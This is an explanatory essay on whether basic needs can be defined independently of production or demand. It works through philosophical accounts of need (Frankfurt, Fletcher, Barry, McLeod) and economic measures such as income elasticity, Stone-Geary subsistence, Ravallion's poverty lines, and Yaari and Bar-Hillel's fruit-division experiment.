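# Can basic needs be defined without reference to production or demand?

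## What it means to define needs independently

A basic need is something a person must have, whatever their particular goals, to avoid serious harm. Food, water and shelter are the usual examples. Philosophers, aid agencies and health services use the idea to decide what to provide first when there is not enough for everything. Economists mostly work with what people buy and what firms make, and critics suspect that "need" has no settled meaning apart from these. The definition above is therefore provisional, and the dispute is over whether anyone can specify what counts as a basic need without looking at output or purchases.

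Suppose a man has a bacterial infection and will lose his leg, and perhaps his life, unless he takes an antibiotic. He has no money, distrusts doctors, thinks the swelling will go down by itself, and does not want the drug. He still needs it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* summarises, used a sick person's need for medicine as his example of a need that does not depend on desire. Yet the man adds nothing to demand for antibiotics, because demand is what people are willing and able to pay for at given prices and incomes, and he is neither willing nor able to pay for the drug.

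Wanting something is also different from demanding it. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith wrote that a very poor man might like to have a coach and six, but that this is "not an effectual demand" because nobody will ever bring a coach to market to satisfy it. People also demand things they do not need. HealthKnowledge's *Concepts of Need and Social Justice*, a British public health teaching text, gives the example of antibiotics for a viral cold, which patients ask for and doctors prescribe even though the drugs do not work on viruses. Antibiotic sales are therefore a poor measure of need, because they include people with colds and leave out anyone with an infected leg who did not buy the drugs.

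### Need as a kind of necessity

Most analyses begin from the form "A needs X in order to Y", as in "Mary needs a hat in order to avoid sunburn". Fletcher argues in *Needing and Necessity* that such claims belong with claims about what must be the case, partly because "Hillary must have water but she doesn't need it" sounds like a contradiction. Adapting the linguist Angelika Kratzer's work on "must", he takes a need claim to mean that A has X in every possibility that fits some standard and in which Y comes about. "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" is true if she has at least that many in every outcome where she wins under the election rules.

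Nothing in the word "need" fixes the standard. "Hillary needs water" could be about a law that makes citizens carry water, or about her prize plants, or about her own dehydration. So nobody can read off a list of basic needs from the meaning of the word. Someone has to supply the Y and the standard, and the working definition does this by making Y the avoidance of serious harm and the standard the way human bodies and their surroundings actually work. Pölzler (2021), in *Basic needs in normative contexts*, reports broad agreement on roughly this reading. His example is a hunger striker, who does not have the goal of eating and needs food anyway. (Philosophers disagree over whether avoiding harm is itself just one more goal.)

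If any of five things would do, none of the five is necessary, and the person needs whatever the five have in common. This is why needs are distinguished from satisfiers. A satisfier is a particular good, service or arrangement that meets a need in given circumstances, as rice or bread meets the need for food energy. Gasper, in the handbook entry *Needs*, passes on a warning from humanitarian work against confusing the two. Assessors who write "they need relief food" have already chosen a response, and they stop considering cash payments or jobs that might feed people better.

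A person needs a particular satisfier only when nothing else would meet the need. Fletcher makes the point in passing with a corkscrew, which a person needs only if there is no other way to open the wine. The man in the example needs to be rid of his infection, but he needs this antibiotic only if nothing else would clear it, and whether anything else would depends partly on which drugs firms make. Claims about satisfiers therefore depend on facts about production in a way that claims about needs may not. Much of the dispute over whether industry "creates needs" probably arises because some people are talking about needs and others about satisfiers.

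Health planners make a similar distinction between needing health and needing healthcare. HealthKnowledge quotes a 1971 definition under which a person needs healthcare only if an effective and acceptable treatment exists for their condition. Someone with an incurable disease therefore needs health but not healthcare. The British health service often defines need as "capacity to benefit", which has the same result. Under both definitions, the discovery of a cure creates new healthcare needs even though the patients are no sicker than before.

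A need also has a threshold, the level at which it counts as met. The shortfall is the distance between that level and what the person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day for a healthy life and can get 1,500, so her shortfall is 500. If she had 2,600, her shortfall would be zero, and the surplus would not offset anybody else's hunger. A demand schedule has no such threshold, because it gives only the quantity people will buy at each price and doesn't mark 2,000 kilocalories as different in kind from 1,900.

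A revealed preference is one that economists infer from what a person chooses. One reason they favour choices as data is that this method leaves the judgement of what matters to the chooser. Boulding, in *The Concept of Need for Health Services* (1967), recorded the corresponding complaint that the concept of need treats a person as a machine that takes in food as fuel and gets spare parts from the surgeon. He thought both concepts had strengths and weaknesses. The hungry woman's case shows the weakness of choice as evidence about need. If she spends her last coins on bus fare, an observer may conclude that she preferred the bus to bread at those prices and with that income, but she is still 500 kilocalories short. If she has no coins, the observer has no purchase to infer a preference from.

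### Four ways of counting people in need

Social services that charge nothing cannot use willingness to pay to measure need, so they have to define it another way. In *Taxonomy of social need*, Bradshaw (1972) set out four definitions that administrators and researchers were already using, often without saying which one they meant.

- Normative need is a shortfall from a standard that an expert lays down, such as the British Medical Association's standard for an adequate diet.
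- Felt need is what people say they want when someone asks them.
- Expressed need is felt need turned into action: the person applies, or joins the queue.
- Comparative need belongs to people who resemble those already receiving a service but do not receive it themselves.

Bradshaw considered the case of a council that wants to know how many old people need public housing. To measure normative need, a researcher surveys the area and counts old people whose homes are overcrowded or lack basic amenities. In the same survey, the researcher can ask whether they would like to move, which gives felt need. The council's waiting list gives expressed need. To measure comparative need, the researcher studies the council's existing elderly tenants and then estimates how many people outside council housing share their characteristics. The four totals will generally differ. Bradshaw called the waiting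 list the easiest of the measures to obtain and the most inadequate, because it includes people who have since found housing and leaves out people the rules bar from applying.

Only expressed need comes close to demand. Bradshaw uses the two terms interchangeably, but expressed need does not require the ability to pay. A person on the list for a free service has asked for it, as Smith's poor man could also have done. Felt need is the same as want. Normative and comparative need can exist when nobody wants or asks for anything, as when a health visitor calls on a new mother who would rather she stayed away. Public health experts accepted a need for fluoride in the water supply long before the public felt it, demanded it or received it. Conversely, people want, request and get the less essential kinds of cosmetic surgery without expert endorsement, though Bradshaw allowed that the experts'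 judgement might be at fault.

Comparative need is independent of demand but depends on supply. If the council demolished its last flat, no old person would have a comparative need for one, because there would be no tenants left to resemble. That result is absurd for a definition of need, though not for a rough method of finding people a service has overlooked. Normative need is closest to the working definition but still differs from it. Bradshaw notes that experts set different standards, and that their judgments may reflect how much money they think a problem deserves and whether available skills can solve it. It seems better to treat all four as ways of finding out about need, each with its own errors. Bradshaw repeatedly asked which part of the total was "real need", and left the answer to the policymaker.

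### Three senses of "independent"

The claim that needs are independent of production and demand can mean three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

Definitional independence holds if the definition of need does not refer to output or purchases. Evidential independence holds if investigators can find out what people need without using data on output or purchases. Causal independence holds if what is produced or bought does not itself alter what people need.

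The man with the infected leg shows that a need can be independent in one sense but not in another. Suppose that for years his neighbours have bought antibiotics for their colds. Heavy use of a drug favours the bacteria that resist it, and his infection now resists the standard treatment, so he needs a second, costlier drug. His need for that drug depends causally on what other people bought. It is still definitionally independent, because he needs the drug to avoid losing his leg, and we can state that without mentioning purchases. Evidential independence depends on the tools available. A laboratory can test the bacteria directly, but in a district without one, a doctor might have to guess at resistance from local sales figures. She would then be using purchases as evidence of a need that she does not define by purchases.

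One could reply that his underlying need, to be rid of the infection, never changed, and that only the satisfier did. That seems right, so anyone who asserts causal dependence should say whether it applies to the underlying need or to the satisfier.

Sunburn is by definition a burn from the sun, but a fever is a high body temperature, whatever the cause. Bacteria can cause fevers without "fever" meaning "bacterial infection". Similarly, evidence that advertising, cities or new machines change what people need would count heavily against causal independence but would not affect definitional independence. To refute definitional independence, a critic has to show that no one can say what a need is, or where its threshold lies, without referring to output or purchases.

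### How exact a definition has to be

A definition could pass that test by being empty. Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, quotes Aristotle's remark that some conditions are necessary because life, or the good, is impossible without them. She observes that few people will disagree with this, but that the agreement ends once someone says what human existence and the good consist in. Aristotle might have listed meat, wine, leisure and democratic institutions for the male citizen, and much less for women and slaves.

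A determinate notion of need should clearly include water for a dehydrated person and clearly exclude Smith's coach and six, along with the new leather seats that a Ferrari owner is said to need in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example. It should also give a reason for putting the threshold in one region and not another. A threshold of 2,000 kilocalories is principled if the woman's health fails below it, but arbitrary if it merely records what her neighbours eat. Arbitrariness is a real risk because refrigerators, central heating and internet access have all moved from the list of wants to the list of needs within living memory. A sceptic may conclude that a need is only a desire that society has come to expect people to satisfy.

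An independent definition of needs does not have to draw a sharp line. Fletcher describes Felipe, whose life is going very well until he contracts an illness. Without a transplant he will live and keep his capacity to act, but with moderate pain for long periods, much less enjoyment and less ability to pursue his projects. Fletcher thinks Felipe clearly needs the transplant, and uses the case to argue against any threshold set at survival or minimal functioning. Others may find it borderline. A definition can leave some cases like this open and still be useful, just as "fever" is a useful term even though no single tenth of a degree makes a dramatic difference. The definition runs into trouble if too few cases are clear, or if the unclear ones can be decided only by checking what people in Felipe's position usually buy.

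Pölzler doubts that there will ever be a single true list of basic needs, because a list of what a state owes its own citizens may differ from a list of what it owes future generations. The lists can still be determinate, provided each one specifies how serious a harm it concerns.

### Facts that give reasons

People argue about this question more heatedly than about most questions of definition because they expect a claim about needs both to state a fact and to give a reason to act. Whether John, who has a migraine, needs a painkiller seems to be a matter of fact, but anyone who knows that he needs one also seems to have a reason to give him one. Philosophers who think that facts alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do will find this suspicious. Pölzler asks how a fact about what people ought to do could belong in the same category as the fact that Everest is the highest mountain.

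One response is that need claims are value judgements. Bradshaw takes this view from Ronald Walton, for whom "X is in need" means that X is in a certain state, that the state is incompatible with the values of X's society, and that it should therefore change. Fletcher argues against a stronger form of this view, on which a need simply is a moral requirement that someone help. If an unconscious, badly dehydrated person is somewhere nobody can reach, nobody has a duty to bring them water, because nobody can. The person still needs water, so the need doesn't depend on a duty to help.

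Not every need gives others a reason to act. An arsonist needs a match, but nobody has a reason to give him one. A basic need does give others a reason, because serious harm is at stake. Calling a harm "serious" is a value judgment, so a definition that relies on the word is not free of values. It can still be independent in the sense meant here, which concerns only output and purchases. But if the only way to settle which harms are serious were to see what people will pay to avoid them, the definition would depend on demand.

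## Defining needs by what people buy

An economist could accept that dependence and argue that it is a strength. Purchases are on record in household surveys, so two researchers who disagree about what people ought to have can still agree on what they bought. Each buyer also knows things about their own body, work and family that no expert knows. If a family goes without new shoes to keep the stove lit, they have ranked warmth above shoes, and nobody had to do the ranking for them. (Proposals to direct AI systems by people's preferences rest on similar reasoning.)

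There are also political reasons to rely on people's own choices. Culyer, in *Need, greed and Mark Twain's cat*, argues that nothing in a social scientist's training entitles them to judge the worth of other people's desires. In his view, we need resources for some further end, policymakers with a legitimate mandate choose the ends, and social scientists work out how to achieve them at least cost. Culyer does not conclude that needs are whatever people buy. But someone who agrees with him about social scientists and also distrusts policymakers has little to rely on except the choices of the people concerned. Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, reports a related complaint from followers of the economist Amartya Sen, who think it paternalistic to judge justice by whether needs are met, because people may want to use their resources for something else.

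Hunger is probably the best practical case for the demand approach. The example of the woman who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day assumes that her requirement is known, but researchers usually don't know a person's requirement. *A Revealed Preference Approach to Measuring Hunger and Undernutrition* starts from this problem. Researchers disagree about calorie thresholds, the thresholds vary between individuals, and people absorb nutrients imperfectly. The paper looks instead at which foods people eat. Hunger is painful, so a hungry person gets most of their calories from the cheapest staple and turns to tastier foods only once the hunger has eased. Suppose two women each eat 1,900 kilocalories a day, one almost entirely as rice and the other with fish and fruit. The woman living on rice is more likely to be short of food, though a single calorie threshold would classify both women the same way.

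This is a good argument for using purchases as evidence of need, but not for defining need by them, because the researchers are trying to detect the bodily effect of eating too little. A definition based on demand has to identify the needed goods or amounts from the purchases themselves.

### Goods whose share of spending falls

Economists call a good a necessity if its share of household spending falls as income rises, and a luxury if its share rises. A good's income elasticity is the percentage by which spending on it rises when income rises by one per cent, so necessities have an elasticity below one. If a household with 100 a week spends 55 on food, and a household with 200 spends 85, income has doubled but food spending has grown by only about half. Food's share has fallen from 55 to 42.5 per cent, so food is a necessity.

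The category can be narrower than food as a whole. *Does consumption inequality mirror wealth inequality in the survey of consumer finances?* treats food eaten at home as a relative necessity and food eaten out as a luxury. Aguiar and Bils (2013), in *Has Consumption Inequality Mirrored Income Inequality?*, compare rich and poor households' spending on luxuries and necessities to correct for errors in American survey data. The labels describe well how spending varies with income, which is all this correction requires, but they are a much worse guide to what people need.

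A smoker who buys the same number of cigarettes at any income, for 10 a week, spends 10 per cent of his budget on them when he earns 100 and 5 per cent when he earns 200. The income elasticity of his demand is zero, so by this test cigarettes are more of a necessity than food. He may need nicotine in some sense, because stopping would make him miserable for a while. But people do not need cigarettes to avoid serious harm, and in the long run smoking causes it. Other addictive goods will tend to pass the test too, because addicts protect their spending on them when money is tight.

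The test can also misclassify a need as a luxury. If poor households never see a dentist because they can't afford to, and richer households do, then dental care's share of spending rises with income and it counts as a luxury, even though an abscess does the same damage at either income. This mistake is most likely with goods that poor people need but go without, which are the goods a list of needs is supposed to identify.

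Another problem is that the test nearly always has to class some goods as necessities. A household that spends its whole income must spend every extra unit of it on something, so the income elasticities of its purchases, weighted by their budget shares, average exactly one. Unless every share stays constant, some goods must be below one and others above it. Even among millionaires, second cars count as necessities if spending on them grows more slowly than income. The test only compares goods with other goods in the same budgets, and it sets no level at which anyone has enough.

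### Subsistence quantities in a demand system

The Stone-Geary demand system does provide thresholds. Geary and Stone published its main elements in 1950 and 1954, and Sancho (2024), in *Stone–Geary meets CES*, describes it as a standard utility function shifted to include minimum levels of consumption. Spending on good i is

pᵢgᵢ + bᵢ(m − Σpⱼgⱼ)

where m is income, pᵢ is the price of the good, and gᵢ is a fixed quantity that economists often read as the subsistence amount. The sum in the brackets is the cost of the subsistence amounts of all goods together. Whatever income remains after that cost is the "supernumerary" income, and the household spends a fixed fraction bᵢ of it on good i.

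The formula follows from assuming that the household chooses the quantity xᵢ of each good to maximize the sum of bᵢ log(xᵢ − gᵢ). At the maximum, an extra unit of money must add the same amount to this sum whichever good the household spends it on, so bᵢ/[pᵢ(xᵢ − gᵢ)] is the same for every good. Spending on each good above its minimum is therefore proportional to bᵢ. Since the bᵢ add up to one, each good gets the fraction bᵢ of the money left after buying the minimum quantities.

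Suppose there are two goods, food and everything else, each with a price of 1. Let the subsistence amounts be 40 units of food and 10 of everything else, and the fractions 0.3 and 0.7. A household with an income of 100 first sets aside 50 for subsistence. It then spends 15 of the remaining 50 on food and 35 on everything else, for totals of 55 and 45. If the price of food doubles, subsistence costs 90 and only 10 remains. The household now spends 83 on food and gets 41.5 units, barely more than the minimum. The main attraction of the subsistence reading is that the model separates the amount people keep buying when prices rise from the amount they will give up, without needing a nutritionist to set the minimum.

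The model is undefined below an income of 50, because at least one quantity would fall below its minimum and the model would have to take the logarithm of a negative number. Putting an income of 30 into the spending formula anyway gives 34 for food, which is more than the whole income, and −4 for everything else. A household that cannot afford subsistence is a clear case of need, but the model doesn't describe what such a household does. An income of 30 is still 20 below the line, but the line comes entirely from the behaviour of people above it.

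The subsistence line is also hard to estimate from spending data. With prices fixed at 1, the two spending equations in the example simplify to 25 + 0.3m for food and −25 + 0.7m for the rest, and a researcher who observes only incomes and spending can recover only these equations. Subsistence amounts of 40 for food and 10 for the rest fit them, but so do 34 and −4, or 31 and −11. To choose between these pairs, the researcher has to see how spending responds when prices change and assume that the formula is right. The income of the poorest household in the data also limits how high the model can set subsistence for everyone. If someone in the sample lives on 35, total subsistence cannot be 50, because the model would be undefined for that person. The researcher must lower the subsistence figures or leave the person out. Fitting the model to group averages avoids the contradiction, but only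 because averaging hides the poorest people's incomes.

Estimates of gᵢ can also be negative when the data do include price changes, typically for goods that people readily give up when the price rises. A subsistence amount cannot be negative. The same procedure produces the positive estimates, by finding the numbers that make the curve fit. Interpreting negative figures as marking goods that nobody needs therefore would not show that the positive figures are subsistence amounts. A positive gᵢ for cigarettes, for example, would fit a smoker's behaviour very well.

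Finally, the system assumes that food takes the same fraction of each extra unit of income for rich and poor alike. Rimmer and Powell, in *Demand Patterns Across the Development Spectrum*, describe comparisons between countries that seemed to contradict this, because that fraction declined as people consumed more. If the true relationship is a curve, a straight line fitted to richer households will be too flat, and extending it down will tend to overstate how much food people buy at low incomes. Estimates of subsistence could then differ between two populations with identical bodies because one was richer.

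### A poverty line taken partly from spending

In standard economic theory, a poverty line is the lowest cost of reaching a given level of utility at current prices. The World Bank economist Ravallion (1998), in *Poverty Lines in Theory and Practice*, points out that this explains how to convert a poverty level of utility into money, but not how to choose that level. Demand data can show that a household prefers one basket to another, but not that the preferred basket is enough. Ravallion therefore thinks that setting a poverty line requires information from outside demand theory, such as nutritional requirements.

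The method Ravallion calls "cost of basic needs" does this, and dates back to Rowntree's study of poverty in York in 1899. Analysts start with the food energy people need for good health and for the level of activity the analysts think they should be able to sustain. Many diets supply that energy, so analysts choose one close to what poor people already eat. They might take the average diet of the third-poorest tenth of the population and work out how many people cannot afford enough food and other essentials. That tenth lies between 20 and 30 per cent of the way up the population, so if the resulting poverty rate is outside that range, they try another group. Early versions of the method ignored people's preferences and looked for the cheapest adequate basket, an idea that survives in the least-cost diets reviewed in *Are Healthy Foods Affordable?* (2025). Ravallion worries that the results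 can be so foreign to how people live that they are a doubtful basis for policy.

Needs for clothing, rent and fuel are harder to define, because they have no measure like calories for food. The American poverty line that Orshansky developed in 1963 was three times the cost of food, because the average American household then spent a third of its budget on food. Ravallion asks why the average household's food share should determine what poor people need.

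Ravallion's own proposal bases the allowance for non-food needs on what people go short of food to buy. Suppose an adequate diet costs 100, and households with a total budget of exactly 100 spend 70 on food and 30 on other things. Since they could have bought the whole diet but gave up some of it for those other things, he argues, 30 is a reasonable minimum allowance for non-food needs. Adding it to the cost of the diet gives a poverty line of 130. In general, if b is the cost of the diet and f(b) is what households with a budget of b spend on food, the line is 2b − f(b).

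He also sets an upper limit. He assumes that people first buy enough food to survive, then basic non-food items such as shelter and presentable clothes, and only then the rest of the food they need for work and social life. Anyone who actually spends 100 on food must therefore have already covered their basic non-food needs. If such households spend 160 in total, the poverty line should be no higher than 160, compared with 300 using Orshansky's multiplier.

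Going without needed food to buy something is better evidence of need than buying alone. But the inference works only if people never give up needed food for something they don't need. If 10 of the 30 spent on non-food items goes on tobacco, the poverty line includes tobacco as a basic need. The line also changes when spending habits change. If households with a budget of 100 cut their food spending to 60, the line rises to 140. That is the right result if landlords have raised rents, but more doubtful if people have taken up gambling, and the spending totals alone can't show which has happened.

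Analysts can also set the non-food allowance without basing it on spending. Allen's *Absolute Poverty* combines a least-cost diet with an explicit budget for non-food items. With an explicit budget, somebody is responsible for each item, and a critic can ask why it is there. Ravallion doubts that people would agree on such a list or that it would stay relevant as living standards rose. These doubts are reasonable, but they concern whether people would agree on a list, and some people can be right about what is needed even if others disagree.

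The method takes less account of people's choices than it may appear to. Ravallion grants that, on one common reading of the method, a woman can count as poorer in the situation she prefers. Arndt and Simler (2004), in *Estimating Utility Consistent Poverty Lines*, think the method has a credible claim to be the best available, but they look for ways to make its poverty lines represent the same level of utility everywhere. A household can also reach the poverty line without meeting its needs. With a budget of 130, it might spend 85 on food, 15 less than an adequate diet requires, and still not count as poor because it could have bought enough.

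So Ravallion's line is only partly based on demand. The figure of 100 depends on what bodies require and on a judgment about how active people should be able to be. The procedure uses purchases to help choose the diet and to arrive at the figure of 30, which estimates something that nobody has measured directly. Someone who thought that needs were independent of demand by definition could use the whole procedure without contradiction.

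### Money and habit

Any definition based on purchases gives more weight to people with more money, and none to someone like the man with the infected leg, who has no money. Two patients with the same infection may need the antibiotic equally, even if one would pay 500 for it and the other has only 5. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people with similar incomes, but that only helps them compare people within each group. If everyone in the poorest group goes without the drug, researchers will find no demand for it in that group, even if people there need it.

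People may also stop wanting things they have long gone without, and philosophers call the resulting wants adaptive preferences. A woman who has eaten last and least since childhood may buy little food for herself, say that she is content, and spend any extra money on her sons. Her demand for food is low, but she needs as much iron as anyone else.

Survey answers are consistent with this kind of adjustment. Researchers have asked people what income they regard as the absolute minimum, and Ravallion reports that the answer tends to rise with the respondent's own income. If the typical answer were 60 plus two-fifths of income, someone living on 50 would name 80 and someone living on 200 would name 140. Researchers often set a "subjective poverty line" at the income where the typical answer equals the respondent's income, which is 100 in this example. The pattern does not prove that poor people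 have lowered their expectations, because richer respondents may have raised theirs or may have larger families. Either way, a person's idea of the minimum depends partly on what they are used to.

One could object that most adaptation is reasonable. A painter who loses her sight and takes up the cello has changed her wants sensibly, and it would be odd to insist that she really still wants to paint. To treat the underfed woman's case differently, we have to believe that she lacks something she must have, and her wants can't be the evidence for that. A supporter of the demand approach might complain that this assumes the independent notion of need in dispute. But a blood test can detect her anaemia, so evidence could at least support the assumption.

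The obvious fix is to define needs by what people would buy if they were well informed, free of addiction and had enough money. The man with the infected leg would then buy his antibiotic, and the smoker might give up cigarettes. This gives more sensible answers, but it loses most of what made demand attractive, because nobody can observe these purchases and someone has to judge what counts as being well informed. The worst difficulty is defining "enough money". If it means enough to cover basic needs, the definition is circular. If it means some other sum, such as the average income, people with that much will buy plenty of things they don't need, and someone still has to sort the needs from the rest.

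### An experiment with fruit

Even with equal incomes and no addiction, what people will pay may leave out something that matters. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) tested whether people's judgments of a just division depend on whether the same numbers describe a bodily difference or a difference in taste.

The respondents had to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards. In one version, doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Both men care about the fruit only for the vitamin and want as much of it as possible. In the other version, Jones likes grapefruit, will pay up to $1.00 a pound for them, and detests avocados. Smith likes both equally and will pay up to $0.50 a pound for either.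 The two men are in the same income-tax bracket, so Smith's lower price doesn't mean he is poorer.

Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980, typically aged 18 to 23. At the end of their entrance examination, they had five minutes to answer a single problem by choosing the most just of five divisions. The vitamin version went to 163 people and the willingness-to-pay version to 122 others.

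| Jones gets | Smith gets | Vitamin F, Jones / Smith (mg) | Chose it in the vitamin version | Chose it in the willingness-to-pay version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 / 600 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 / 900 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 / 800 | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 / 750 | 8% | 24% |
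| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 / 600 | 2% | 35% |

When the choice was about vitamins, a large majority chose the division that gave both men the largest possible equal amount. When it was about tastes, no division won a majority, and the most popular one had the largest total, although it gave Jones twice as much as Smith. The difference between the two results is far too large to be due to chance.

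Yaari and Bar-Hillel then reduced how much Smith benefited from the fruit. When his body got only 20 milligrams from each piece, 82 per cent of 146 new respondents again equalised the vitamins, which now meant giving Smith 8 of the grapefruit and all the avocados. When Smith would instead pay only $0.20 a pound, 6 per cent of 102 respondents chose that division, and 47 per cent gave Jones every grapefruit. But people were willing to compensate Smith for absorbing less only up to a point. When he got 9.1 milligrams from each piece, equalising would have left Jones with 2 grapefruit, and only 38 per cent of 52 respondents chose it.

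In another version, put to 145 people, the men differed only in how much vitamin they believed the fruits contained, and nobody knew the truth. Here 34 per cent split each kind of fruit equally and 51 per cent equalised the amounts of vitamin that the men believed they were getting. Yaari and Bar-Hillel note that if both men would pay one cent per milligram, their different beliefs would lead Jones to offer $1.00 for a grapefruit and Smith to offer $0.50 for either fruit. The same calculation applies to the men whose bodies differ. Demand could therefore be the same whether the two men differed in metabolism, belief or taste. Respondents thought that these differences mattered to a just division, but they cannot be identified from what the men are willing to pay.

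Miller takes the results to show that people see a practical difference between needs and tastes. He also cites later work in which participants allocated teaching in basic subjects, such as mathematics, differently from teaching in optional ones, such as theatre. In other studies, people gave priority to needs but would sacrifice some of them for large gains in efficiency. These findings seem fairly solid as evidence about ordinary judgments of justice. Yaari and Bar-Hillel got almost the same answers to the vitamin problem from economists in Israel and the United States, though they had no evidence that anyone would divide real fruit the same way.

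We can learn much less from the experiment about how to define need. The vitamin problem doesn't use the word "need", and it mentions no harm from going without vitamin F and no amount that would be enough. For all the respondents knew, both men had plenty already. Yaari and Bar-Hillel classified the problem as one about needs because human bodies need vitamins, so they assumed the distinction rather than finding it in the answers. The respondents may have been reacting to the doctors' authority, or to milligrams being easier to compare between people than enjoyment is. A majority view about who should get the grapefruit could not by itself settle what a need is.

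Yaari and Bar-Hillel did not think the line between needs and tastes was always clear. They borrowed the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, and asked whether this is a need, a taste or something else, such as a matter of productivity. The answer depends on whether he must have the marble whatever he wants out of life, or only because he has set out to be a sculptor, and what he would pay for it does not show which.

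## Instrumental, functional and intrinsic needs

Miller's early book *Social Justice* (1976) separates needs into instrumental, functional and intrinsic ones, which differ in what has to be true for someone to have them. A sculptor's need for marble is instrumental if it depends on his wanting to carve one particular statue. It is functional if it comes from his work as a sculptor, however he feels about his next commission. It is intrinsic if he would come to serious harm without the marble.

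An instrumental need holds only relative to a goal the person happens to have. Someone needs a key if they want to get through a locked door and have no other way of opening it. In *Two Philosophies of Needs*, McLeod (2015) gives the example of needing a comfortable place to write while he is working on his article. The need ends when he stops for the day, although he still cannot write without such a place.

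A functional need comes with a role or activity. A surgeon needs steady hands because operating requires them, even on a day when she is bored and doesn't care how the operation goes. She can lose the need by resigning, but not by changing her mind about what she wants halfway through an operation. People also have functional needs in roles they never chose. A conscript needs boots that fit, and he may have no goal that being a soldier serves. His need then can't be explained as instrumental to the goal of having the role, as the surgeon's perhaps could.

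Miller held that A has an intrinsic need for X if A will suffer harm without it. The man with the infected leg needs his antibiotic in this sense. Miller explained harm as whatever interferes with the activities essential to a person's plan of life. Thompson, in *The Complexity of Justice*, a review of the book, saw advantages in this account. An observer can say what someone needs without approving of their plan, and people who are used to very little do not need less for that reason. But a pyromaniac's plan of life requires matches and easy access to buildings. Thompson thought that the pyromaniac actually needs psychiatric help, and that once we start rejecting plans because they harm other people, we will have to reject many more than Miller suggested.

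Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, makes a different objection, which matters more here. Miller defines a plan of life as a "definite and stable idea of the kind of life that he wants to lead", and people can change their minds about that. Miller's intrinsic needs therefore look like instrumental needs for one very large goal. It seems better to reserve "intrinsic" for needs that don't depend on any chosen goal or role, and to ask whether there are any.

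### Barry's argument

The political philosopher Brian Barry thought there were none. His argument in *Political Argument* (1965), as McLeod and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy report it, goes roughly like this:

1. Whenever someone says that a thing is needed, it makes sense to ask what for.
2. So "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y".
3. Any reason to provide X comes from the value of Y.
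4. So need is never basic. Once we know which ends matter and what they require, talk of need adds nothing.

Barry conceded that when we say a person needs something, we usually have one of a few ends in mind, such as health. He thought this changed nothing, because the need was "still derivative" and the only interesting questions were about the ends.

Two later philosophers defended versions of the first two steps. Alan White, in *Modal Thinking* (1975), held that if someone needs to do something, there must be something they need to do it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him as a sceptic alongside Barry, but McLeod thinks that White's "end-states" include any outcome, whether or not anybody is aiming at it. Antony Flew, in *The Politics of Procrustes* (1981), made the much stronger claim that a person's needs are tied to their wants, including the wants they would have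 in better conditions. On this view, an unconscious patient needs a drip because he would want one if he were awake.

The difference between White and Flew affects whether needs can be defined independently of demand. Someone could accept all four of Barry's steps, name survival as the end, and work out from physiology what survival requires. Need would then be derivative, but its definition would mention neither output nor purchases. If Flew is right, every need follows from some actual or hypothetical want, so anyone defining basic needs has to decide which hypothetical wants count. The proposal to look at what well-informed people would buy has the same difficulty.

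### Needs without goals

David Wiggins and Garrett Thomson reject Barry's second step. If someone says that Mary needs a hat, it is reasonable to ask what for, since she might want to keep off the sun or look smart at a wedding. If someone says that the baby needs its nappy changed, the same question is bizarre, because anyone who knows what babies and nappies are already knows the answer. Wiggins concluded that in some need claims the meaning of "need" fixes the purpose, which is to avoid harm, though his full definition is more elaborate. Avoiding harm is then part of what "need" means in these claims, not a further end that explains the need.

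The nappy example is not very good evidence for this. If an immigration officer tells a traveller "You need a passport", the traveller won't ask what for either, but the passport is necessary only for entering the country. The traveller can tell the purpose from the setting, and we may be able to tell the nappy's purpose from what we know about babies. The question sounds odd because the answer is obvious, but an answer can be obvious without being part of the meaning of a word.

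McLeod's reply is better because it concedes more to Barry. He grants that everything we need, we need for something, but denies that the "something" must be an end, goal or purpose. "Brown needs food in order to survive" normally means that Brown cannot survive without food. Survival is an outcome here, and the sentence is true whether or not Brown or anyone else is trying to achieve it. Instrumental needs also depend on facts of this kind. Wanting to breathe gives someone a reason to look for oxygen, but it does not make oxygen necessary for breathing.

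McLeod's main example is a plant in a drought, which needs water and would need it even in a world without minds. If needs depend on goals in the ordinary sense, the plant has no needs of its own, which is hard to believe. An opponent could stretch "goal" to cover biological functions, such as the function of roots in taking up water. McLeod answers that the plant's needs explain what its roots are for, so those functions cannot be the source of its needs. A biologist might prefer to explain roots by natural selection, but an opponent who appeals to functions has already given up the claim that needs depend on what anyone wants.

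Fletcher points out that newborns undeniably need nourishment and have no aims. Some people will call a plant's "need" a figure of speech, but it is much harder to say this of a baby's. Parents usually want their baby to live, but an abandoned baby needs milk even if nobody wants it to survive. McLeod adds that human beings can form goals only after they have had enough food and care to develop the capacity. It would be strange to call the milk a means to goals that did not exist when the baby drank it.

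These cases show that some needs do not depend on goals, but not that such needs matter. Bindweed needs water just as a rose does, yet most gardeners see no reason to water it. The cases therefore do not challenge Barry's third step, the one he cared about most, which is that the reason to provide something comes from the end it serves.

### "In order to avoid harm"

People who believe in intrinsic needs may simply have picked a goal, avoiding harm, and stopped mentioning it. Ragnar Ohlsson, one of the philosophers McLeod criticises, says that their distinction is really between goals people choose arbitrarily and a goal that everyone can take as given. Wiggins himself treated the claim that a person needs something absolutely as equivalent to the claim that they must have it to avoid harm. Fletcher, who favours an account in terms of harm, admits in a note that it may erase the difference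 between intrinsic and instrumental needs, but does not discuss the problem further.

We can test the suspicion by supposing that the person drops the goal. If McLeod stops wanting to write, he no longer needs the comfortable room. If the man with the infection stops caring about his leg, he will still lose it. Both claims contain the words "in order to", but only the first depends on what the person is trying to do.

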